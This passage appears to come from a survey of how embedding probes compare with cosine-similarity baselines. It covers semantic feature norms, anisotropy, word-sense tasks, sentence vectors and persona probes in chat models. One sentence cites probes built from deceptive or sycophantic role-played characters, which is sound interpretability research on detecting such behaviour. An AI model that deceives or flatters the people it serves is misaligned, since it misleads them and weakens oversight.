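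Rare features also matter less than they seem to. About 67% of the McRae features occur with only one noun. *Dandelion* is the only flower in the norms, as Devereux and colleagues point out, so when it is the test word, no training word has the feature "is a flower". But these features make up only about 23% of the noun-feature pairs. The average noun still has about ten features that it shares with other nouns, enough to fill the list of predictions.

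Most of the limit probably comes from the compression. A model that copied its input would get every feature right, but PLSR must first reduce the 2,526 values to k numbers, presumably the same 25 as for BERT. Even without this restriction, a model might not learn to copy its input when trained on fewer than 500 words.

In terms of Xu and colleagues' theory of usable information, the 0.27 describes what one restricted family of predictors can do with one input. It is not a limit on the information in that input, or a strict limit on what the same predictors can achieve with other inputs. For example, BERT's vector for *dandelion* may lie close to those of other plants and so help predict its features, while the column for "is a flower" is zero throughout the training data and so can't help predict any feature.

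The choice of k also lowers some scores. Herasimchyk and colleagues chose it by mean squared error. Raising k from 80 to 300 increased this error on Buchanan but raised F1 on the test words from 0.18 to 0.21, close to the supposed upper bound of 0.22.

They are right that these scores cannot show which norms BERT captures better. But a score close to the ceiling means that, with this method, BERT's embeddings are nearly as useful for predicting the features as the features themselves, so it doesn't count against BERT.

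### Neighbourhood accuracy

Herasimchyk and colleagues used neighbourhood accuracy to test whether the mapping recovers similarity between words. For each word, they found the ten nearest neighbours of its predicted feature vector by cosine similarity and counted how many were also among the word's ten nearest neighbours in the norms.

| Input and target | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
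| BERT to the real norms | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Real norms to themselves | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| BERT to shuffled features | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| BERT to random numbers | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Chance within a test set | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The paper does not include the calculation in the last row. Each test set contains a tenth of the words, or about 54 for McRae. If the search for neighbours covers only the test set, ten random neighbours will include, on average, 10/53 (19%) of the correct ones. The same calculation matches the scores for random features in the other norms.

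So the mapping recovered nothing about the neighbourhoods of the shuffled features. This fits the explanation that its F1 of 0.10 came from guessing common features. If the mapping had learned which random features belonged to which words, neighbourhood accuracy should have been above chance too.

The real norms are clearly different. The mapping covers 60% of the distance from chance to the score for mapping the norms to themselves for McRae, about 62% for Buchanan and 51% for Binder. Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the mapping captures a geometry shared by BERT and the norms, but not the specific properties behind it.

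Neighbourhood accuracy can't support the second half of that conclusion, because it doesn't measure whether the predicted properties are correct. Suppose that, for every word, the mapping swapped its predictions for "has wings" and "has wheels". The cosine similarities between predicted vectors would stay the same, so neighbourhood accuracy would not change, even though the mapping would now predict that cars have wings. A mapping that predicted every feature perfectly would have perfect neighbourhood accuracy, so a high score is compatible with both correct and swapped features.

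A neighbour baseline that copied the features of the training words closest to *raven* in BERT's embeddings would test the argument more directly, but Herasimchyk and colleagues do not report one. It would be hard to beat, since the single nearest neighbour did very well on the McRae norms in the bi-encoder study described earlier.

### Norms with the gaps filled in

The McRae norms, which include only features that at least five of the 30 participants listed, leave out even more than the CSLB norms. They record teeth for *tiger* but not for *cat*, so a model that correctly predicts teeth for *cat* loses points.

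Oneata and colleagues addressed this by asking the language model GPT-4o whether each of 278 features applied to each of 1,854 things. They dropped features with fewer than five positive examples, which also removed the one-off features. On a sample of ten features, GPT-4o's labels matched 94–100% of the positive labels in the original norms.

They then trained a separate logistic regression for each feature, with no shared compression, and subtracted from each F1 score what a probe would get by guessing according to the feature's frequency. The average margin was 49.8 points for the language model Gemma and 39.1 for GloVe. These margins are much better evidence that embeddings can predict individual features than the earlier F1 scores were. However, the labels came from a language model, so some of Gemma's success may reflect judgements that the two models share.

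Category bias remains a problem. For example, the things that taste good are all foods. For each feature, Oneata and colleagues measured how far its positive examples fell into a single category. This measure correlated with the probe's score at 0.54 for Gemma and 0.56 for GloVe, so probes tended to do better on features that a category could predict. The correlations are far from 1, but Oneata and colleagues did not compare the probes with a cosine baseline, which could have shown whether similarity also explained the remaining variation in scores.

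### The same noun in different sentences

Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023) make a stronger case for property inference in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*. They trained PLSR and other models to predict the norms from BERT embeddings, mostly from layer 8, then applied the models to individual occurrences of a word in context.

Some of their results are easy to explain by similarity. When a word has two unrelated meanings, such as a garden *hose* and *hose* worn on the legs, the McRae norms list features for each meaning separately. After training without these words, PLSR predicted the features of the right meaning with an average precision of 0.50. But BERT probably places the clothing sense of *hose* near words for other clothes, and PLSR could have predicted its features from theirs.

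The predictions for *fire* suggest that this happens. For uses involving cooking or warmth, the most distinctive McRae features included "found in kitchens", "requires gas" and "an appliance", which describe an oven rather than a wood fire. Chronis and colleagues note that the McRae norms contain words close to the more concrete senses, such as *oven* and *gun*.

They also ran a cosine baseline. In a corpus labelled with word senses, they compared over a million pairs of occurrences of the same noun. Cosine similarity correlated with the similarity of the senses at 0.41, both for the predicted McRae features and for BERT's original vectors. The mapping preserved the differences between senses but made them no easier to detect.

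Their experiments on grammar are harder to explain this way. They compared sentences such as "They consumed five ugly meals" and "They consumed an ugly five meals". Linguists have argued that the second construction treats the noun as a single unit of measurement. The predicted value of the Buchanan feature "measure" for *meals* rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and "unit" rose from 0.04 to 0.13. Across 1,000 sentences, "measure", "one" and "unit" were among the five features that increased most. The other two, "green" and "grow", have no obvious explanation.

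In another experiment, Chronis and colleagues swapped the subject and object in 486 sentences, so "A chambermaid stuck her head around the corner" became "a head stuck her chambermaid around the corner". Moving a noun into the subject position raised its predicted Binder ratings for features associated with living things, such as "Human", "Body" and "Biomotion". A classifier using the predicted ratings distinguished subjects from objects with 80% accuracy in the original sentences and 73% in the swapped ones.

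The noun is the same in both versions, so its usual category cannot explain the change. The direction of the change also matches what linguists would predict. Still, the subject position may move a noun's vector towards those of people and animals, which often occur as subjects, and the predicted values of all the features associated with living things would then rise together. A researcher could test this by checking whether a neighbour baseline on the same contextual embeddings predicts the same changes.

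### Changing the embeddings

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, constructed vectors for 360 words from the hidden states of language models and measured their positions along 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. These positions correlated highly with people's ratings of the words. Steering a word along one axis also changed the model's ratings of that word on other scales, in proportion to the cosine similarity between the axes.

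*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports related experiments on token embeddings, the vectors that enter a model's first layer and the closest equivalent to BERT's layer 0. Neither study tested BERT's predictions of the McRae features, but both give reason to doubt that embeddings encode only similarities between words and not particular properties.

The side effects also show how hard it is to separate a property from general similarity. If the axes for two properties point in similar directions, changing one property changes the other. The cosine similarity between two axes in the model also predicts how strongly people's ratings on those scales correlate. A probe for one property may therefore respond to the other even if the model represents both.

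## Word senses and sentences in transformers: what distorts cosine similarity

A probe can beat a cosine baseline only because something unrelated to the property being probed distorts the cosines. In a transformer, the cosine similarity of two vectors may depend on where a word appears in its sentence, how common the word is, or how much wording two sentences share. Researchers can correct some of these distortions without labels. If they don't, the baseline may be too weak to test the probe usefully.

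### Anisotropy

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words from different sentences. This average would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. BERT and the older network ELMo were also anisotropic, except in ELMo's input layer.

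If two random words have an average cosine similarity of 0.99, then two uses of *dog* with a similarity of 0.95 are less alike than an average random pair. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average similarity between random words in each layer from the similarities measured in that layer.

Newer models are no less anisotropic. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 between random pairs in multilingual models, at the layers where the languages overlap most. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports values above 0.90 in several Qwen models. The highest of these values is 0.9999, which *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports for the raw states of Mamba-130M, which is not a transformer. Two vectors are about 8 degrees apart at a cosine of 0.99 and 0.8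 degrees apart at 0.9999.

A high average need not hurt a baseline, though. Suppose that every vector is the sum of a shared vector m and an individual part d at right angles to it, and that all the individual parts have the same length. Then

cos(x, y) = μ + (1 − μ) cos(d_x, d_y), where μ = ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖d‖²)

If the individual parts of unrelated words have an average cosine of 0, μ equals the average cosine of random pairs. With μ = 0.99, an unrelated pair scores 0.99 and a pair whose individual parts have a cosine of 0.5 scores 0.995. The scores fall in a tiny range but stay in the same order, so every item keeps its nearest neighbour and a well-chosen cut-off works as well as before.

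Subtracting the random average from every cosine doesn't change the order either. It makes layers and models easier to compare but can't make a baseline more accurate. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* also divides by 1 − μ, which in this idealised case recovers the cosine of the individual parts exactly.

### A few dominant dimensions

Real vectors are less tidy. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one term for each dimension i:

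cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia. They also deleted the dimension with the largest average and correlated the cosines from before and after the deletion. The last column of the table gives the squared correlation. A low value means the deleted dimension largely determined which pairs looked similar.

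| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest dimension | r² after deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 0.987 |

In GPT-2, the largest dimension adds a similar amount to the cosine of most pairs, so deleting it preserves most of the variation between pairs. Deleting the top three lowers r² to 0.23. In BERT's layer 11, the largest dimension varies from token to token, and the cosine depends almost entirely on that one dimension out of 768.

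The dimensions that dominate cosine similarity respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11, the average cosine between two first tokens is above 0.99 in both GPT-2 and RoBERTa, compared with 0.62 for other tokens in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa. Although these dimensions dominate cosine similarity, setting them to zero in GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the models' word predictions. This mismatch was smaller in BERT.

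In the earlier toy example, *robin* (3, 4) and *sparrow* (4, 3) had a cosine of 0.96, and *robin* and *hammer* (4, −3) had a cosine of 0. Suppose the vectors also have a third dimension that depends on position in the sentence, with a value of 50 for *robin* and *hammer* and 10 for *sparrow*. The cosine of *robin* and *sparrow* becomes 524/√(2,525 × 125) ≈ 0.93, and that of *robin* and *hammer* becomes 2,500/2,525 ≈ 0.99. A neighbour baseline now groups *robin* with *hammer*, but a linear probe can keep its accuracy by giving the third dimension a weight of zero.

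If the third value were 50 for all three words, the cosines would be 0.9996 and 0.99. The average would be higher than before, but *sparrow* would again be the nearest neighbour of *robin*.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) recommends two of the usual checks for each layer: the average cosine of random pairs, and the length of the mean vector divided by the mean length of the vectors. For vectors of length 1, the square of the second is almost exactly the first, because the squared length of the mean equals the average dot product over all pairs. Neither check would detect a dimension with a mean of zero and an enormous variance. Timkey and van Schijndel point out that such a dimension could control the cosines without raising their average.

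### What each correction repairs

Suppose that over a large sample of words the first two toy dimensions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, while the third has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, with no correlation between them. The usual corrections give these cosines:

| Vectors | *robin* and *sparrow* | *robin* and *hammer* |
|---|---|---|
| Before adding the third dimension | 0.96 | 0.00 |
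| With the third dimension | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Centred | −0.81 | 0.80 |
| Standardised | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Centred, top component removed | 0.96 | 0.00 |

**Centring** subtracts the mean vector, which removes whatever all the vectors share. It would fully correct the distortion if the third value were the same for every word, but it fails here because the third dimension still varies much more than the others.

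**Standardising** also divides each dimension by its standard deviation. This restores the right order, although the third dimension still counts as much as each of the other two. Standardising works on one dimension at a time, so it can't isolate a dominant direction that runs across many dimensions.

**Removing top components** deletes the directions along which the centred vectors vary most, whether or not they line up with single dimensions. One of these directions may carry the property under study. For example, if the sentences come from two very different topics, a baseline for topic would lose the direction that best separates them.

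Timkey and van Schijndel tested the corrections against human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Standardising was the most reliable and improved the match with the ratings in every layer except BERT's early ones. Centring alone did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions vary greatly. Removing the top seven components after centring generally helped, but the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still matched the ratings poorly. Replacing the values in each vector with their ranks helped in every layer, though often by less.

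After correction, the final layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers did, or better. Earlier studies, which used uncorrected cosines, had found little sign of word meaning in the final layers.

Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the vectors, but this seems to matter much less. In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) gave sentence vectors random lengths while keeping their directions, then retrained small neural networks as probes on ten tasks. With BERT, the AUC for predicting sentence length stayed at 0.973, and the AUC for detecting two swapped words fell from 0.938 to 0.937. When they randomized the directions and kept only the lengths, the AUC for swapped words was 0.556, so vector length does carry some information.

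### Whether anisotropy is harmful

Researchers at first treated anisotropy as a defect of the models, largely because it damages similarity measures, but later work disputes that view. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the arguments on both sides.

One objection is that useful structure is itself anisotropic. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) shows that an even spread in all directions conflicts with both tight clusters and the objectives of linear classifiers. If the means of two classes lie far apart, for example, the data stretch along the line between them, so the spread can't be even.

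*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) goes further and concludes that the outlier dimensions in a network's last layers are crucial to its decisions. When the researchers rewarded isotropy while fine-tuning BERT-family models, the early layers changed but the last ones stayed highly anisotropic. Deleting dominant dimensions from GPT-2 and XLNet had little effect, which seems to conflict with this conclusion. But those models were predicting words without fine-tuning, and a dimension's dominance matched its influence best in BERT.

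There is also no agreement on the cause. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) finds anisotropy in transformers for other kinds of data as well as text, and links it to attention that focuses sharply on a few tokens. Bernas and colleagues argue that the structure of language and the dynamics of training both favour a small number of directions. Training methods certainly make a difference. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), which compares versions of Llama, one form of contrastive training gave the lowest similarity between random words. Another form, combined with attention in both directions, gave the highest. (Contrastive training pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes others apart.)

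Part of the dispute comes from using "anisotropy" for two properties. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) distinguishes the average cosine from IsoScore, which measures how evenly the data are spread across all the dimensions. Centring can bring the average cosine close to zero but leaves IsoScore unchanged, so a model can seem less anisotropic by the first measure without improving on the second.

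*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* found that the two model families with the best transfer between languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also the most anisotropic. Anisotropy made some measurements of what the languages shared unreliable, but it didn't prevent transfer. Probes could still identify the language of a text from directions that are lost in a projection onto the top components. Cosine similarity gives these low-variance directions very little weight.

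### Frequent words

Cosine similarity is too low for common words. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, using BERT and the WiC dataset, which pairs sentences that use the same word with either the same meaning or different meanings. They estimated each word's frequency in BERT's training text and regressed cosine similarity on the logarithm of that frequency.

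They ran the regression separately for same-meaning and different-meaning pairs, so a difference in meaning between common and rare words could not produce the effect. Frequency explained 13% of the variance in the first group and 14% in the second (correlations of about −0.36 and −0.37). The effect remained after they controlled for the number of senses, part of speech and whether the word had the same form in both sentences.

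Word frequency matters for any baseline that uses a single cosine cut-off. The best cut-off on WiC was 0.8, with an accuracy of 66%. Among the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, 54% were same-meaning pairs according to the human labels, but only 25% had a cosine above the cut-off.

On a second dataset, where people had rated similarity from 1 to 10, frequency explained 12% of the variance in cosine similarity for pairs of the same word and 6% for pairs of different words. Adding frequency to a regression that predicted the human ratings raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%. A linear correction for frequency is therefore not enough, though a separate cut-off for each frequency band might help more on a task like WiC.

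The likely reason is that the vectors of a common word are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, Zhou and colleagues took ten occurrences and found the smallest ball that contained all ten vectors. The ball's radius correlated with the word's log frequency at 0.62. Words with many senses also have larger balls, but frequency still improved the prediction of radius when the regression included the number of senses.

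Bernas and colleagues found that the input vectors of frequent words moved less during training in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models. This looks like the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found, but both findings can hold because Zhou and colleagues compared a word's contextual vectors across sentences, not its single input vector.

### Word senses: cosine against trained probes

*Lost in Context?* compares cosine similarity with trained probes on word senses, using the final layers of seven models. It measures the average cosine between uses of the same word in the same sense, and between random words. It also trains two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to judge whether two words have the same sense, given their vectors joined end to end. It trains them on 20,000 pairs and tests them on 2,000 others.

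The "rescaled gap" in this table is the difference between the two averages, divided by 1 minus the random average. The paper does not include this calculation.

| Model | Same word and sense | Random words | Gap | Rescaled gap | Linear probe | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 64% | 86% |
| BERT | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 63% | 86% |
| SenseBERT | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 65% | 88% |
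| RoBERTa | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 64% | 81% |
| DeBERTa | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 64% | 86% |
| XLNet | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 60% | 60% |

*Lost in Context?* concludes that the gap reflects how well a model encodes senses, because the two models with tiny gaps also have the worst network scores. But GPT-2's gap could not have exceeded 0.03, and rescaling moves it from second lowest to highest. Rounding makes the rescaled value very uncertain (about 0.4 to 0.86), but even the low end is above BERT's value.

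The linear probe's scores are low for a reason that has nothing to do with the vectors. As with hypernyms, a linear score on joined vectors is a sum of one term for each word. Let r and m be the vectors of *bank* in its river and money senses. Then

s(r, r) + s(m, m) = s(r, m) + s(m, r)

The pairs on the left have the same sense and those on the right do not, so no linear probe can label all four correctly. Cosine similarity compares the two vectors directly and can get all four right, an advantage that more training data can't remove.

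A fairer linear probe would take as input the products uᵢvᵢ of the two vectors' matching dimensions. If the vectors have length 1, equal weights would reproduce cosine similarity, while fitted weights could remove the effect of a dominant dimension. The probe's gain in accuracy over cosine similarity would then measure how much reweighting the dimensions helps.

The network can combine the two vectors. Its 86% accuracy for BERT is good evidence that the vectors distinguish senses, though the evidence would be weaker if many of the different-sense pairs contained two different words, because the network could classify those pairs just by checking whether the words match. *Lost in Context?* gives no cosine accuracy for the same pairs, so how far the network beats cosine similarity is unknown. The 66% on WiC comes from different pairs and a different mix of layers.

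The 60% accuracy for XLNet and GPT-2 may reflect how the probes were trained more than the models themselves. Timkey and van Schijndel found that one dimension in XLNet's final layer had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Such differences in scale don't affect the accuracy of the best possible probe, but they may make a network train badly. Standardising the inputs would test this. GPT-2 is also at a disadvantage because it reads only the words before the target, which may not be enough to determine its sense.

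Individual examples show how much a word's position in its sentence affects cosine similarity. *Microscopically*, *petitioner* and *second* had the highest same-sense similarities in BERT, all above 0.98, and in each example the word opened its sentence. *Pictorial*, used in one sense at various points in its sentences, averaged 0.38, below the 0.47 for random words.

### Nearly orthogonal sentence vectors

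In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) argue that cosine similarity is a poor guide to what sentence vectors have in common. They represented each sentence in three ways: as the average of its token vectors, as the vector of the special token at the start of the input, and as the vector of one random token.

In all four models they studied, the average was close to the random token. The marker vector was close to the other two in RoBERTa, quite dissimilar in BERT, and almost orthogonal to them in DeBERTa and Electra. Nastase and Merlo then trained linear probes on each representation for the 216 tasks of the FlashHolmes benchmark, which range from grammatical agreement to reasoning. These are the average scores for two groups of tasks:

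| Model | Morphology: average | Morphology: marker | Syntax: average | Syntax: marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.706 | 0.698 | 0.752 | 0.705 |
| RoBERTa | 0.667 | 0.339 | 0.723 | 0.435 |
| DeBERTa | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.795 | 0.622 |
| Electra | 0.904 | 0.878 | 0.819 | 0.774 |

The Electra results support Nastase and Merlo's claim that nearly orthogonal vectors can perform alike. The DeBERTa results do not, because its two representations differ by 13 and 17 points, although Nastase and Merlo describe them as very close in performance. The gap on the semantic tasks is smaller, at 6 points, but many of those tasks have the same score to three decimals for all three representations, so the choice of sentence vector probably didn't affect those scores.

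RoBERTa, their main example of close vectors with different scores, is also doubtful. The marker scored about 0.333 on many tasks. A probe that gave every item the same label would get this score if the benchmark averages F1 over two equally common classes. The probe may therefore have failed to learn anything, which would not show that the marker's vector lacks the information. Electra's random token is a better example. Its vector is close to the average vector, but it scores 0.696 on morphology, while the average scores 0.904. This gap is unsurprising because one token carries less information about a sentence than all its tokens together.

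A more basic difficulty is that the cosines compare two vectors for the same sentence, while a probe depends on how the vectors for different sentences differ. Suppose the average vectors are (10, 0, 1) for singular subjects and (10, 0, −1) for plural ones, and the corresponding marker vectors are (0, 10, 1) and (0, 10, −1). The two vectors for any sentence then have a cosine of 1/101, or about 0.01, but the third coordinate of either one shows whether the subject is singular or plural.

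Now suppose the marker vector is (10, 0, 0) for every sentence. Its cosine with the average vector is 0.995, but it contains no information about the subject. Anisotropy alone could therefore produce both of the paper's main findings. Nastase and Merlo compared the raw vectors. Centring each representation on its own mean before the comparison would show how much of the pattern remains.

Even equal scores don't show that two representations encode a property in the same way. As the invariance proof established, rotating the vectors doesn't change the accuracy of a linear probe newly trained on them. If Electra's marker vectors were a rotated copy of its average vectors, new probes would do equally well on both, but a probe trained on one might fail completely on the other.

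Nastase and Merlo address this objection with a transfer test. They used 4,004 English sentences with 14 patterns of phrases, such as a singular noun phrase followed by a plural prepositional phrase and a singular verb phrase. A neural network compressed each sentence vector to five numbers and produced from them a new vector. Its task was to come closer to another sentence with the same pattern than to seven sentences with different patterns, so guessing would succeed one time in eight. They trained it on one representation and tested it on all three, with these F1 scores:

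| Training → test | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Electra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average → average | 0.999 | 0.936 | 0.325 | 0.997 |
| average → marker | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.174 | 0.999 |
| marker → marker | 0.896 | 0.789 | 0.227 | 0.955 |
| marker → average | 0.910 | 0.793 | 0.130 | 0.971 |

For Electra, this is a convincing answer to the objection. A network trained on one set of vectors worked just as well on another set almost at right angles to it, which would be very unlikely if the encodings were rotated copies. The result also fits the toy example, in which the two sets have different means but vary along the same direction.

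The test is less conclusive for the other models. DeBERTa is the only other model with nearly orthogonal vectors, and the network barely worked on it even when the representation didn't change. A network trained on the averages did well on RoBERTa's marker vectors, scoring 0.943, which adds to the suspicion that the benchmark probes failed to train on those vectors. The test also covers only one kind of property, in artificial sentences with few patterns, so the other benchmark tasks could still involve different encodings.

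Nastase and Merlo conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of dimensions, which cosine similarity doesn't reflect. This is plausible, but they did not try a centroid or neighbour baseline on any of the 216 tasks. Their results are a reason not to use cosine similarity to judge whether two representations contain the same information, but don't measure how much a probe gains over cosine similarity within one representation.

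### Shared wording

Corrected cosines may still track wording more than meaning. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this with sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses most of the original's words but changes its meaning. For "a black dog chases a white cat", the paraphrase might be "a pale cat flees from a dark hound" and the distractor "a white dog chases a black cat". A model passes if the original and paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

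The researchers used vectors of length 1, so ranking pairs by distance gives the same order as ranking them by cosine. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 made errors at every depth, though fewer in the later layers. Instruction tuning helped mainly in the later layers but did not remove the problem. Two models trained to produce embeddings were almost perfect when the distractor named a different entity, but they performed poorly when only an attribute or a relation changed, as in the example with the dog and the cat. Their errors suggest that a few dominant dimensions in models not trained for similarity don't fully explain the problem.

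Shared wording also affects metrics for scoring text. BERTScore, which compares texts by the cosine similarity of their contextual embeddings, scored a distractor at least as high as the correct summary for 64% of news articles. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model assigns to the text, did so for 20%.

The errors were most common around the middle layers, where linear probes were worst at identifying the input token from its vector. Overlapping words can thus raise the cosine similarity between two sentences even in layers where the words are harder for a probe to identify.

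Word overlap can raise or lower the score of a sentence-level baseline. If most polite examples contain *please*, a nearest-neighbour baseline may score well by matching that word. If the test set consists of near-identical sentences with opposite labels, each sentence's nearest neighbour will tend to have the wrong label, and almost any probe will look good by comparison. Reporting the baseline separately for items with high and low word overlap would reveal both problems.

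## Personas in dialogue models: a large gap between probe and neighbours

Sun and colleagues tested whether the hidden states of three chat models reveal which of 30 personas, or assigned characters, a model is playing. A linear probe recovered far more of this information from the same vectors than a neighbour baseline did. This is a good reason not to search such vectors by cosine similarity, but it is much weaker evidence about how the models represent personas, because every input included the text describing the persona.

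### The conversations

Sun and colleagues wrote the 30 personas by hand, each with a short backstory and a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation). The personas vary in formality and expertise (two levels each) and in emotion and subject area (five kinds each). Each persona held four conversations on each of five topics: a hobby, technical instruction, emotional support, financial advice and informal troubleshooting. This gave 600 conversations per model, each with 15 replies. The models were the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

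The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token before each reply, when the model has read the conversation so far but has not started to answer. This gives 9,000 vectors per model at each layer. They recorded six layers and report their main results for the deepest one.

They split the conversations into two halves, trained on one and tested on the other, then swapped them. Each half contained two of the four conversations for every persona and topic. So for every test conversation, the training set included two others with the same persona and topic.

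### Four measures on the same vectors

The score is an AUC, calculated for one persona at a time. The persona's own states are the positives, the states of the other 29 are the negatives, and the final figure is the average over all 30. Sun and colleagues compared four ways of producing the scores:

1. **Linear probe.** A logistic regression learns one weight vector for each persona, after standardising every dimension.
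2. **Cosine kNN.** Each persona's score is its weighted share of the ten training states nearest to the test state.
3. **Cosine kNN in a supervised subspace.** The probe's 30 weight vectors form the rows of a matrix W. A singular value decomposition of W finds directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much of the weights they account for. The researchers kept the first ten, replaced each state with its ten dot products with these directions, and ran the cosine kNN again.
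4. **Cosine kNN on principal components.** This is the same procedure with the ten directions along which the training states vary most, whatever the persona.

They chose all the directions using only training data. The last row of the table is the gain from the second measure to the third, divided by the gap between the first two.

| Measure | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
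| Cosine kNN, all dimensions | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine kNN, ten directions from the probe | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine kNN, ten principal components | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |
| Share of the gap closed by the probe's directions | 69% | 59% | 59% |

The probe outperforms plain cosine kNN by 18 to 23 points, but its performance varies a lot and is much weaker for Qwen than for Llama.

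### Why the principal components matter

Reducing the vectors from 4,096 dimensions to ten raised the neighbour method's AUC by 10 to 14 points, but the gain depends on which directions remain. Reducing them to ten principal components instead lowered the AUC by 2 to 4 points, and no number of components that the researchers tried, from 1 to 50, did better than the full vectors. Irrelevant dimensions add noise to every cosine, but removing most dimensions isn't enough to produce the gain.

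Persona directions seem to account for little of the vectors' length. In a related analysis, Sun and colleagues measured the share of the states' squared length that lies in ten probe directions fitted to all turns together. For Llama, this share fell by 0.0071 over the conversation. They describe this as a relative decline of about 18%, so the share must be about 4%. The cosine of two full vectors mostly reflects the other 96%.

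In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three larger models answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, averaged the states for each role, and found the principal components of the averages. The first component had roles such as bard and ghost at one end and reviewer and consultant at the other. Persona differences dominate these components because averaging over the same questions cancels much of the variation in what individual answers were about. In ordinary chat responses, the same components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance, and Lu and colleagues attribute the rest to content and syntax.

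The contrast is less clear for Llama than for the other two models. Its ten principal components score 0.749, almost as high as the full vectors, so they contain nearly everything the neighbour method can use.

The supervised subspace is also not independent evidence, because it comes from the probe. The decomposition writes W as USVᵀ, so the probe's scores for a state x, before offsets, are

Wx = US(Vᵀx)

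If the researchers had kept every direction, the projected state Vᵀx would determine all the probe's scores. When a probe separates the personas well, neighbours in the probe's own directions will very likely do so too. The third measure shows that ten directions contain most of the information the probe uses, but it cannot confirm that the probe has found a representation of personas.

Directions from another source would be a stronger test. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) took a subspace from the model's output weights for the possible answers and compared it with random and principal-component subspaces of the same size. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) took directions from the average states of role-played characters, some honest and some deceptive or sycophantic. For most pairs of datasets, probes restricted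 to three of these directions transferred better than probes on the full states.

### A neighbour baseline with a low ceiling

Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of baseline. With ten neighbours, at most ten of the 30 personas can score above zero, and all the others tie. Let h be the share of a persona's states that have at least one neighbour with the same persona. The remaining states score zero, so the best they can do is tie with the negatives, and

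AUC ≤ (1 + h)/2

If h is 0.5, the AUC cannot exceed 0.75, even if the eleventh neighbour would have been right every time. The probe has no such ceiling, because it gives every persona a graded score. The ceiling does not affect the comparison between the two subspaces, since both use the same kNN.

The topics may also have made the neighbours less accurate. Sun and colleagues mention templates for the user's messages, so conversations on the same topic may contain much the same user text at the same turn. For any topic and turn, the training half contains 60 states, only two of which have the right persona. If a state's ten neighbours were drawn at random from those 60, they would predict its persona no better than chance.

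In the earlier example of polite and rude sentences, the centroid baseline avoided this problem because averaging over a balanced sample cancelled out the effect of topic. The personas are also balanced, since each one discusses every topic equally often. Scoring a state by its cosine similarity to each persona's mean vector might therefore close much of the gap. Sun and colleagues do not report this baseline, so their result is more about neighbours than about cosine similarity in general.

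### Corrections for anisotropy

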